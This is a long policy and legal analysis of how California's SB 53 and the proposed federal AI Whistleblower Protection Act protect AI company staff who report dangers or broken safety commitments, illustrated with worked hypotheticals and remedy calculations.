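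Without such a process, a complaint may reach only a manager who wants to launch on time, and he can reject it. The process also brings the complaint to directors, who may care less about one launch date and more about a lawsuit or a scandal. The manager knows that the board will see his response, so he has a reason to write one he can defend.

Leopold Aschenbrenner said OpenAI formally warned him for sharing a memo about its security with board members. The company itself would have to take a similar concern to the board if a covered employee raised it through the new process and tied it to a catastrophic danger or a breach of the framework.

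Many companies will find an internal reporting process easy to provide. The sponsors told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had one. The monthly updates and the reports to directors are probably the larger change, because they make it harder for a company to let a complaint lapse.

But the process is too slow for the dispute over two weeks of testing in the worked example. The company could move faster, but if it does only what the Act requires, the launch may come before the researcher's first monthly update and well before the directors see her complaint.

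Anonymity may also offer little protection. If only a few people have seen a test result, a manager may guess who complained about it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Act does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify the person. The Act also does not specify who should run the reporting process, so an in-house lawyer might do so, although her duty is to the company rather than to the employee.

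SB 53 also sets a lower standard for using the internal process than for protection against retaliation. An employee may use the process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief, which requires some objective basis. Suppose she hears a rumour that the company skipped a test, believes it and reports it anonymously. She has used the process properly, but if her manager works out who she is and demotes her, a court may find that the rumour was not reasonable cause, and she would then have no claim under the new section.

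The lower standard makes sense for the reporting process, since a company should want to hear about a possible danger before anyone has proof. But it encourages employees to report based on evidence that may be too weak to qualify them for legal protection.

### One safeguard, three people who know about it

Suppose a large frontier developer has built a filter to stop a new model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. In its published framework, the company promises that outside specialists will spend four weeks trying to get past the filter before any release. The company stops them after one week to meet a launch date, even though one of them has already got past the filter twice. It then releases the model and states that it followed its framework.

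A safety researcher who runs the company's biological tests is a covered employee and can report the danger itself. To do so, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the model gives expert-level help not already available in similar form elsewhere, and that one attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The two successful attempts are useful evidence, but the three missing weeks show only that nobody knows how good the filter is.

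She has a much easier case on the broken promise, since the framework commits the company to four weeks and it allowed one. She can report both matters to her manager, the anonymous process or the Attorney General, and no contract may prevent her from doing so.

A product engineer notices from the launch schedule that the tests ended early. He builds the subscription service, so he is probably not a covered employee. Section 1102.5 still protects him if he reports the broken promise and the false statement. It would not protect him if he said only that the filter seemed unsafe. If the framework had promised "appropriate" outside testing, he might have nothing to report. The company also does not have to give him access to the anonymous process, though the Institute for Law & AI argues that section 1102.5 would protect him if he used it to report a violation.

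The contracted tester who got through the filter has the least protection of anyone, even though she knows the most about its weaknesses. She works for an outside firm, and since the September amendments the bill no longer covers people like her. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, point out that a non-disclosure agreement can forbid an evaluator from raising concerns with the developer's board, a regulator or the public. A court might refuse to enforce such an agreement if she reported to the government, but she could not count on that.

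If an employee of a developer's contractor reports a violation by the developer, Section 1102.5 may stop her own firm from punishing her, since the section, as the committees summarize it, does not require the violation to be her employer's. But it would not stop the developer from giving its next contract to another firm. Her firm therefore has a reason to keep her quiet, and she has a reason to worry about her colleagues' jobs as well as her own.

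Some contractors may have a better claim. The Institute for Law & AI thinks those who work full-time for one developer on long contracts could argue that they are really its employees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's advice to employers, notes that California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies jointly liable as employers, and suggests that AI developers make sure their contractors also comply with the Act. A specialist who spends one week testing a filter for an independent firm would find it hard to argue that the developer was their employer, alone or jointly.

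### The case for a narrow law

The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the Act's limits but sees one advantage in them. The employees responsible for critical safety incidents are probably best able to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. In the Hamburg experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, false reports rose and prosecutors grew warier, which gives this argument some support. An Attorney General who hears only from specialists may take each report more seriously, which would raise q.

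But this is also a good argument for protecting contracted testers, who are specialists too. If legislators had wanted only well-informed reports, they could have covered everyone who assesses catastrophic risk, whoever pays them. The March version of the bill took roughly this approach to contractors, covering only those who worked on the relevant risks.

Gandhi gave the Public Press other reasons for the narrower scope. He said that if the law protects too many people, more of them could use it unfairly, and that companies need to protect their trade secrets. Secrets do become harder to keep as more people are allowed to disclose them. However, SB 53 protects disclosures to officials and inside the company, not to newspapers or competitors, and it keeps covered employees' reports out of public records. Officials can still leak or be hacked, but protecting trade secrets is a much stronger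 reason not to protect disclosures to the press than to exclude contractors who want to call the Attorney General.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to any protection for reports of legal conduct. They argued that existing law is clear because it protects reports of illegal acts, while researchers working on new technology often disagree about what counts as a risk. The Fifth Circuit had a similar worry in 1984 about nuclear engineers who disagreed with a design. The threshold of 50 victims partly addresses this objection, since few ordinary disagreements at work involve a danger of that size, but it also creates the uncertainty that Rosenberg and the Institute for Law & AI complain about.

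Luskin thinks lawsuits will be long and expensive because companies will contest each of the law's qualifications. She adds that California's public policy exception may already give dismissed AI employees substantial rights without these qualifications. SB 53 does not take those rights away, but an employee who decides she doesn't qualify under it may never learn of her other rights.

Ganz and Koch mainly criticise the company's duties under the Act rather than the employee's rights. A large frontier developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. If its staff discover a new danger afterwards, the Act does not clearly oblige it to tell the state until the danger has become a critical safety incident, by which time people have usually been hurt. Until then, the state may depend on a covered employee willing to risk her career. Ganz and Koch also cite a survey of staff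 at leading AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not say how many people responded, and people who answer a whistleblower organisation's survey may be unusually distrustful. But an employee who believes q is close to zero has little reason to report, however well the law protects her.

This would have been different if the law had required the company to report serious dangers as it discovered them. Concealing such a danger would then be illegal, and both the product engineer and the safety researcher could report it.

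## What a punished safety employee can recover in California

Suppose the safety researcher in the filter example tells the Attorney General that her company stopped the outside tests three weeks early, and the company dismisses her six weeks later. Her managers say she delivered two projects late, which is true. She may still be able to recover money and perhaps her job under California law, but what she can recover depends partly on whether she reported the broken promise, the danger or both.

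### Complaint or lawsuit

A punished safety employee can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner or sue, but complaining is cheaper. She has a year to file a complaint and can do so online, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Retaliation and Discrimination Complaints*. An investigator then examines the complaint and reports to the commissioner, under the procedure in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024).

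But this route can be very slow. The news site CalMatters (2023) reported that the commissioner had a backlog of 4,878 retaliation claims in April 2023, up from 3,378 in 2021, and that employees could wait years for an investigation or hearing. Even after a favourable decision, the employer may appeal. NELP's *As More Californians Allege On-the-Job Violations, Labor Groups Say Bosses Retaliate* describes a business that appealed for two years before a hearing officer ruled that it owed its workers back pay and should rehire them. The backlog may have shrunk since 2023, but a researcher with a good lawyer would probably still go to court.

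### The late projects

In court, she faces much the same contributing-factor test as nuclear and finance workers under federal law. Once she shows that her report played some part in her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The legislature wrote this test for section 1102.5 claims in 2003, but some courts kept using an older one that required employees to prove that their employer's stated reason was a pretext. The researcher might lose under the older test, because her projects really were late.

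Wallen Lawson lost under it at first. He looked after a paint manufacturer's products in hardware stores, and he complained twice to its ethics hotline that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour. The store would then have to sell the paint at a deep discount, and the manufacturer would not have to buy it back. The company stopped the practice but left the supervisor in charge of Lawson, who often missed his sales targets. It later dismissed him on the recommendation of the supervisor and the supervisor's boss. A federal judge rejected his claim before trial because Lawson had not shown that the complaints about his performance were a pretext for dismissing him.

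Justice Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that an employee can meet her burden even if the employer also had a genuine reason to dismiss her. The same test applies when a judge decides whether the case should go to trial. A safety researcher's late projects therefore do not defeat her claim by themselves. The company has to prove that it would have dismissed her for them even if she had never blown the whistle, which will be difficult if it kept colleagues whose projects were just as late.

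Kruger also quoted a definition of a contributing factor as anything that "tends to affect in any way" the employer's decision. The Second Circuit threw out Trevor Murray's verdict against UBS in 2025 because the trial judge had used nearly the same words, so California's courts may be more generous to employees about what counts as a contributing factor. But they may be stricter about intent, since Kruger accepted that an employee must prove retaliatory intent, which the US Supreme Court does not require under Sarbanes-Oxley.

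### What SB 53 adds to older law

SB 53's whistleblower rules are in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which repeats the 2003 test almost word for word. According to FindLaw's copy, a court may also award attorney's fees to an employee who wins, and may grant an injunction while her case continues. The section does not mention damages, a civil penalty or a presumption of retaliation. An employee can get those only under other laws, which mostly cover reports of violations.

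| | Report of a danger (SB 53) | Report of a violation (older law) |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing-factor standard | Yes | Yes, since 2003 |
| Injunction | Yes | Yes |
| Attorney's fees | Yes | Yes, since a 2020 amendment |
| Damages | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $10,000, paid to the employee | Not mentioned | Yes |
| 90-day presumption of retaliation | Probably not | Yes, through section 98.6 |

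Employers' representatives argued that the 2020 amendment on fees would encourage employees to sue rather than settle, but they did not convince the legislature, according to the law firm Seyfarth's guide, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

A covered employee who reported both a danger and a violation can seek the remedies in both columns, because SB 53's remedies add to those of other laws. If she reported only a danger, her right to damages is less clear. SB 53 was plainly written with such lawsuits in mind, since it sets a burden of proof for civil actions, and the Institute for Law & AI assumes she could recover damages. But an employee who sues under section 1102.5 gets her right to damages from section 1105, in an older chapter of the Labor Code, and a company might argue that section 1105 does not cover a report of danger. She could add a claim under the public policy exception,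 which can also bring punitive damages.

The 90-day presumption would help the researcher a great deal, because the company dismissed her after six weeks. If it applies, a court presumes that the dismissal was retaliation unless the company shows otherwise. Lawyers and officials have differed on which laws it covers. National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023) applies it to section 1102.5, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protected employee conduct* (2023) ties it to section 98.6, a broader ban on retaliation, and to the state's Equal Pay Act.

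LegiScan's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), the text of the law that created the presumption, supports the committee, though the difference may not matter to an employee who reported a violation. Section 98.6 bans retaliation for conduct described in Chapter 5 of the relevant part of the Labor Code, which includes section 1102.5, so that employee can claim under section 98.6 and ask for the presumption there. LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) shows that SB 53's whistleblower rules are in a new Chapter 5.1, which section 98.6 does not name. An employee who reported only a danger would have to rely on a vaguer phrase in section 98.6 about exercising "any rights afforded them", which a court might not read broadly enough to cover her.

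Section 1102.5 also protects an employee if her managers punish her because they think she "may disclose" a violation, while SB 53 bars only retaliation "for disclosing". SB 53 may therefore not help the researcher if managers dismiss her because they suspect she is about to report a danger. This gap closes once she raises the danger with a manager, because that counts as a disclosure.

### What her claim is worth

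Gitau and colleagues put the median pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. The engineers reported these figures themselves, and safety researchers may earn more or less. Suppose the researcher earns $280,000 a year in salary and another $280,000 a year in shares, which vest over four years. The company dismisses her after one year, and she is out of work for a year before finding a job with the same salary but no shares. She loses $280,000 in salary and $840,000 in unvested shares. The original worked example put the cost of retaliation at $2 million, so the remaining $880,000 can represent lower pay later in her career.

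The other assumptions are invented. Her lawyer costs $200,000, which the company has to repay if she wins. Judgment takes four years, and she values money 5 per cent less for each year she has to wait, so a dollar awarded then is worth 82 cents to her now. If w is her chance of winning and D is the damages in millions of dollars, the share of her loss that she can expect the law to restore is

s = [0.82w(D + 0.2) − 0.2] / 2.

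| Chance of winning | Court counts salary only | Salary and unvested shares | Salary, shares and later pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Below 0: she would not sue | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 50% | About 0 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the original example, she reports only if s is above 0.5. For s to be that high, a court would have to compensate all three losses, and her chance of winning would have to be well above one half.

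The value of s depends most on which losses the court counts, and with a 75 per cent chance of winning it ranges from 0.05 to 0.58. Her chance of winning matters nearly as much if the court counts the shares. If it does not, she would recover only a tenth of her loss even if she were certain to win. Delay matters much less, since with even odds and the shares counted, waiting six years instead of four lowers s from 0.17 to 0.15. The civil penalty hardly matters, because an even chance of receiving $10,000 in four years is worth about $4,000.

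Free legal help would improve her position. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which published the analysis by Gitau and colleagues, offers defence grants and connects employees with lawyers who often work for free. If she paid nothing and had even odds of winning, s would be 0.23 with the shares included. She might also settle, which could bring her money much sooner than a judgment.

### Losses that are hard to restore

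The law on unvested shares is unsettled. According to Gitau and colleagues, courts have accepted that an employee can recover equity as damages, but have also called such damages speculative. To award them, a court has to decide whether the employee would have stayed until the shares vested and what the shares would have been worth.

Gautam Shah, a finance director at the gaming company Skillz, had a simpler claim because he sued over options he had already earned. During a dispute about his pay in January 2018, he forwarded a confidential business report to his personal email. Skillz found out two days later and dismissed him for cause the same day, which cancelled all his options. A jury found that Skillz had broken its contracts and awarded him more than $11.5 million, which the trial judge cut to about $4.4 million, according to the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Shah v. Skillz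 Inc* (2024).

The appeal court raised Shah's award to $6.7 million, more than six years after his dismissal. This figure used the average share price after Skillz had gone public and employees could sell their shares, according to *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024), a summary by the law firm Proskauer. The same approach could greatly help a researcher whose employer was private when it dismissed her and has since become much more valuable. But the court also held that stock options are not wages under the Labor Code, so Shah could not recover punitive damages.

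Shah was not a whistleblower. But a safety researcher who emails test results to herself as evidence could give her employer a similar reason to cancel her shares, even vested ones. The ruling that Shah's options were not wages may hurt her less, because his claim to punitive damages depended on the options being wages, while she could rely on the state's policy of protecting people who report danger. A court might also treat other kinds of equity differently from options. Section 98.6, however, reimburses "lost wages and work benefits", so if her shares are not wages, she would have to persuade the court that they are benefits.

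Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a bad reputation among them could end her career in the field. If a rival refuses to hire her because she reported a violation, section 98.6 entitles her to the job and to her lost wages. Section 1102.5 also forbids a new employer from punishing her for a report she made in an earlier job. SB 53 has no similar rule for reports of danger. In either case she would struggle to prove why a company had not called her back, and a court would have to guess what she might have earned there.

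Gitau and colleagues point out that many safety staff are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. Dismissal could force such an employee to leave the country long before a court decides her case, and she could lose years of progress towards permanent residence. California counts immigration-related threats as retaliation, and the Labor Commissioner can investigate some of them without a complaint. A state court could award damages or order the company to reinstate her, but it cannot grant a visa, and it is unclear whether it could order the company to keep sponsoring one.

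The employee's husband may work in the same industry. SB 53's whistleblower section does not mention family members, an omission the Institute for Law & AI criticises, but Section 1102.5 does. If she reports a violation, an employer may not punish her husband for it, and the text does not require him to work for the company she reported. If she reports only a danger, he may have no such protection. He would also find it as hard as she would to prove why a company had turned him down.

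### Why a weak remedy may still deter

Gitau and colleagues observe that a $600,000 payout is hardly a meaningful cost for a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. An injunction could be more of a threat, because it can put the researcher back at work, where she will see the next set of test results.

Under SB 53, a court must grant "appropriate" relief once she shows reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the section's rules, which is much less than she must prove at trial. The court must also consider whether her treatment would discourage her colleagues from using their rights, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she gets her job back within weeks, her salary resumes and her shares keep vesting, which could save most of the $1.12 million she would otherwise lose. But the Act does not say whether the company must let her work on sensitive models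 again or may pay her to stay at home. The company could still dismiss her for something unrelated, such as emailing confidential files to herself.

A lawsuit can also expose the company's records. Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The researcher would ask for the test logs, the launch schedule and her managers' messages, because these bear on whether she had reasonable cause for her report and why the company dismissed her. They might also reveal other broken promises, each of which could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. A judge can keep trade secrets confidential, but managers cannot predict how much will stay out of the news.

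Suppose the managers think she has an even chance of suing and, if she sues, an even chance of winning $1.32 million in damages and fees. The expected cost of dismissing her is then $330,000. If one lawsuit in five would also expose records that cost the company $20 million in bad publicity, the expected cost rises by $2 million. A prudent company would be less likely to retaliate (a lower r) or would settle for more than a court would award (a higher s). The settlement could forbid her to talk to the press, though SB 53 bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures.

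Private arbitration could remove much of this pressure. Many American employers require staff to agree in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator, and federal law generally requires courts to enforce these agreements. An arbitrator can usually award the same damages as a court, but the hearing is private and the employee may get fewer documents from the employer. SB 53 allows an employee to ask the superior court for an injunction, but it does not mention arbitration, which leaves open whether she can still do so after agreeing to arbitrate.

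## The federal bills (May 2025 to December 2026)

In May 2025 Senator Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its agreements the year before, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would let employees take retaliation claims to the Department of Labor and then to federal court, even if their contracts require arbitration. It would also protect many people whom SB 53 leaves out. The bill was still pending in November 2026, alongside larger AI bills that could displace parts of California's law.

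### Who could report, and what

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors paid by anyone engaged in commerce. It sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would cover a small start-up, or a bank that uses AI to approve loans. The ban on retaliation extends to the terms of "post-employment", so a company would probably violate it by cancelling a former researcher's vested shares because she had written to a senator.

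The contracted tester in the filter example would get less protection. Her firm could not punish her for telling a regulator what she found. But the AI developer does not pay her, so it is not her employer under the bill and could end its contract with her firm in response. The bill protects internal reports only if they go to people who work for her employer, so it would not cover a warning to the developer's safety team.

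An employee could report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation includes any breach of federal law connected with AI, and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum level of harm.

A security vulnerability is any lapse that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's defences against foreign spies would fit this definition well. He would still have had to show that the board members who received it worked for OpenAI and could act on it. He would have had no protection for the document he sent to three outside researchers.

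The federal bill would protect an employee who reports outside the company to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", which may not include Congress. Neither covers reports to a newspaper.

The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. A company might argue that handing over test results that reveal a danger but no violation is unlawful, because the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not cover such disclosures.

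### What double back pay is worth

A punished employee would have 90 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor, under a procedure that Congress wrote for aviation workers and that uses the contributing-factor standard. If the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. She would usually have six years to sue, but only if she had complained to the Secretary first. Many of the employees in Moberly's study of Sarbanes-Oxley lost because they missed a 90-day deadline.

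A whistleblower who won her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, compensatory damages and her legal costs. The bill does not mention shares. In July 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative published amendments proposed by Gitau and colleagues, who think a court could probably include unvested shares in back pay or other damages but want Congress to write this into the bill.

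The case of the researcher whose claim was valued under California law shows how much this matters. She lost $280,000 in salary and $840,000 in shares, which would all have vested within three years of her dismissal. The table gives s, the share of her $2 million total loss that she can expect the law to restore. It keeps the earlier assumptions about legal fees and a four-year wait, and ignores interest.

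| Chance of winning | Double salary, no shares | Double salary, shares counted once | Double salary and double shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

She reports only if s is above 0.5. Doubling her salary alone is far from enough, because salary is a small part of what she loses. If the court also doubles the shares, she reports once her chance of winning passes about 60 per cent.

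The two laws differ in most of their terms:

| | SB 53's whistleblower section | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| People | Employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer |
| Danger | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; no minimum harm |
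| Violations | Breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law connected with AI |
| Channels | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can act; an anonymous process at large developers | Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues who can act |
| Remedies | Injunction and attorney's fees; damages not mentioned | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensatory damages, legal costs |
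| Contracts | No policy or contract may prevent a protected report | No contract may waive the employee's rights or require arbitration first |

The last row does not show a difference that matters to employees who are still deciding whether to report. SB 53 forbids contracts against reporting. Under the federal bill, such a contract could not defeat a claim, but the company could leave it in place and let staff believe it was enforceable.

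### The defence in "failure to appropriately respond"

The bill's wording on danger could make it much narrower. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" without further conditions. Gitau and colleagues point out that the AI bill also requires the employer to have failed to respond appropriately, a condition found in no other federal whistleblower law. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and they expect courts to need years to settle what it means. Until then, a company accused of retaliation could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee's report was not protected.

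Suppose the researcher asks for two more weeks of testing and her managers give her two more days. She considers this useless and writes to a regulator, and the company dismisses her. Its lawyers would argue that two days was an appropriate response. The company gives up little by granting the two days, but doing so might remove her protection for everything she says afterwards.

Gitau and colleagues somewhat overstate her burden when they write that she would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. The bill also protects her when she reports conduct that she reasonably believes is a violation, so she could be wrong about the two days and still win. But she would need reasonable grounds on two questions rather than one, and her managers know more than she does about the second, which is how they responded.

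A worse problem is that the bill may not protect an employee's first warning. If she finds a danger on Monday and tells her manager on Tuesday, the company has not yet failed to address it. Read literally, the bill would protect only a second complaint, made after the company had ignored the first. A court might avoid this odd result, but she can't be sure of that when she decides whether to speak.

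There is a case for some condition of this kind, because every developer of a capable model knows of dangers it is already managing, and a regulator gains little from hearing about them. But Congress could deal with that in other ways, such as letting officials set aside reports about risks a company has plainly addressed, while still protecting the people who sent them.

### The proposed amendments

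Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase about responding. They would also extend the bill to breaches of state AI laws, add state regulators to the list of recipients, and protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal or who help a colleague report. Their changes would cover anyone with access to a non-public model under a written agreement, including outside evaluators whom the developer doesn't pay, and the developer could be liable for punishing them.

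Several other proposals would increase the penalties for retaliation. The Secretary of Labor could fine a company up to 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. With the odds in the earlier example, if that company were fined the full amount whenever the researcher won, it could expect to pay $12.5 million on top of the $330,000 for dismissing her. Managers who deliberately took part could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the employee had reported a serious public danger.

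A penalty of that size should make retaliation much rarer, but it would not make the company delay a launch, because managers would owe nothing if they listened to the researcher, did not retaliate against her and released the model on schedule.

Two of the amendments aim to protect employees quickly. One would let a court or official protect an employee's job while her case continues. This may be less necessary than it looks, because Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same aviation procedure and already allows the Labor Department to order immediate reinstatement. The other amendment covers staff on work visas. If a company withdrew sponsorship in response to a report, the employee could get permission to work and protection from deportation for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending.

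The proposal most likely to change a launch decision would protect some reports to the public. An employee could go to the press if official channels had failed to act within a reasonable time or would be futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. Gitau and colleagues concede that this would be unprecedented in the United States, but present it as an alternative to heavier regulation, because companies could act freely and the public would hear of dangers as they arose. In the worked example, protected publicity would restore most of the roughly $9 million of pressure that the company escapes when reports stay secret.

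It would also bring back the vagueness that the same paper proposes removing elsewhere. An employee could go public if a report led to "no adequate action" within a "reasonable period", and a company would dispute the meaning of both terms, just as it would dispute what counts as an appropriate response.

### Eighteen months in the Senate

Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the Senate referred his bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to that committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Legisletter's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed the May 2025 referral as the latest action.

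The sponsors argue that Congress needs information from whistleblowers. In a statement from Senator Coons's office (2025), Grassley said that too many people in AI "feel they're unable to speak up" and that whistleblowers help Congress keep pace with the industry. In *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, his office blamed restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements for keeping staff from contacting the government.

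Supporters looked for ways around the committee. In June 2026 whistleblower protections appeared as amendment no. 6115 to the annual defence bill, which attracts stalled measures because Congress passes it almost every year. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports. This procedure skips committee and debate, but a single senator can stop it. Around the same time, senators of both parties used objections to block bills on subjects from children's online safety to fraud, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026).

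Grassley's attempt failed, since the bill was still pending in November. It is unclear who objected or why, and without a recorded vote it is hard to tell whether the bill has one determined opponent or many.

Other AI bills fared no better before the election. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who wanted companies to maintain a "kill switch" for AI, said that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the session after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks on a safety bill had stalled between Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, an original sponsor of the whistleblower bill.

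### A strong authority without protected staff

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft combined whistleblower protections with federal safety duties for large frontier developers and limits on state law.

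The draft would have needed approval from as many as eight committees, so its drafters split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills passed the House Science Committee in July, while the safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act. That bill reportedly omitted the whistleblower protections. The omission does not necessarily mean that Obernolte opposed them, since he had co-sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill and said that people who identify threats must be able to "speak up without fear of retaliation".

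The FRONTIER Act would create the kind of authority that AI safety staff lack. Developers of the most capable models would have to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development work if the work posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's similar power over the Millstone nuclear plant eventually made its owner yield.

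Grassley's bill would protect staff without strengthening any authority, while the FRONTIER Act would strengthen an authority without protecting staff. In the original worked example, neither change alone put more than about $10 million of pressure on the company, but the two together put $60 million.

If both bills became law, a breach of the FRONTIER Act would be a breach of federal law, so any employee could report it under Grassley's bill without having to show a danger or an inadequate response.

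### What would happen to SB 53

Under pre-emption, federal law displaces state law. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it displaces, and courts also set aside state laws that conflict with federal ones.

In December 2025, President Trump tried to restrain state AI laws by executive order, without a new statute. He told the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and two other agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state laws. He also threatened to withhold some federal money, including broadband grants, from states that kept such laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The administration argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold the country back against China. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". He was right that the order did not repeal anything, and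 SB 53 remains law unless Congress displaces it, a court strikes it down or California changes it. But the threat to funding could discourage other states from copying it.

Grassley's bill has no clause on state law, and a company can easily obey both it and SB 53, so SB 53's employee protections and duties for developers would probably remain in force. An employee who reported only that her company had broken its published safety framework would still need California law's protection, because that breach violates state rather than federal law.

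The Great American AI Act draft is a much greater threat to SB 53. It would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but keep generally applicable laws and rules on how people use AI. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". California could argue that SB 53's whistleblower section regulates employment rather than development. A company could answer that the section applies only to frontier developers and is part of a law that Congress meant to replace.

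Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would be safer, because it applies to every employer in the state. But it protects only reports of violations, so if Congress removed the duty to follow a published framework, the section would remain in force but protect much less of what AI safety staff might report.

Suppose Congress passed Grassley's bill with the draft's pre-emption, and required developers to write a safety plan but not to follow it. In the filter example, the safety researcher could still report the danger if the company had failed to respond to it, and she could now win double back pay. The contracted tester would gain protection against retaliation by her own firm. The product engineer, who knows only that the outside tests ended early, would lose his best claim, because ending them early would no longer break any law. He could still report the company's false statement about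 its testing if that statement broke federal law, for example by misleading investors.

In the earlier illustration, forty-five employees knew of a skipped test, and the chance of at least one report was 83 per cent. If the forty engineers among them could report only a danger that they cannot judge, each engineer's chance of reporting might fall from 3 to 0.5 per cent. The chance of at least one report would then be 52 per cent, even though federal law protected all forty-five. These numbers are again invented, but the chance of a report would still fall as long as a danger is harder to notice than a missing test.

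Federal duties could also improve on California's. If the FRONTIER Act required companies to follow their plans, section 1102.5 would protect employees in California who reported a violation, and the Secretary of Commerce could impose penalties above SB 53's $1 million maximum. Employees in other states would depend on their own state's law until Congress passed a law like Grassley's bill.

### Who wants what

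Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, criticised its pre-emption of state law. Hendrix reports that Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

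The companies have taken clearer positions on the pace of development than on their own staff's rights. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him. Trump answered that strong regulation would drive the industry "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already agreed on disclosure, transparency and outside audits. He did not name whistleblower protection, which suggests that developers were not pressing for it but is only weak evidence that they oppose it.

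### The new Congress

Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The defence bill was the whistleblower protections' last realistic chance of passing before then. On 1 December lawmakers were still trying to add chip export controls to the final version, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and it was unclear whether that version would include amendment no. 6115.

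Democrats won both chambers in November, so Grassley will lose his chairmanship and a Democrat will lead the HELP committee. Three of the bill's six original sponsors were Democrats, so it could be reintroduced with different lead sponsors and much the same text.

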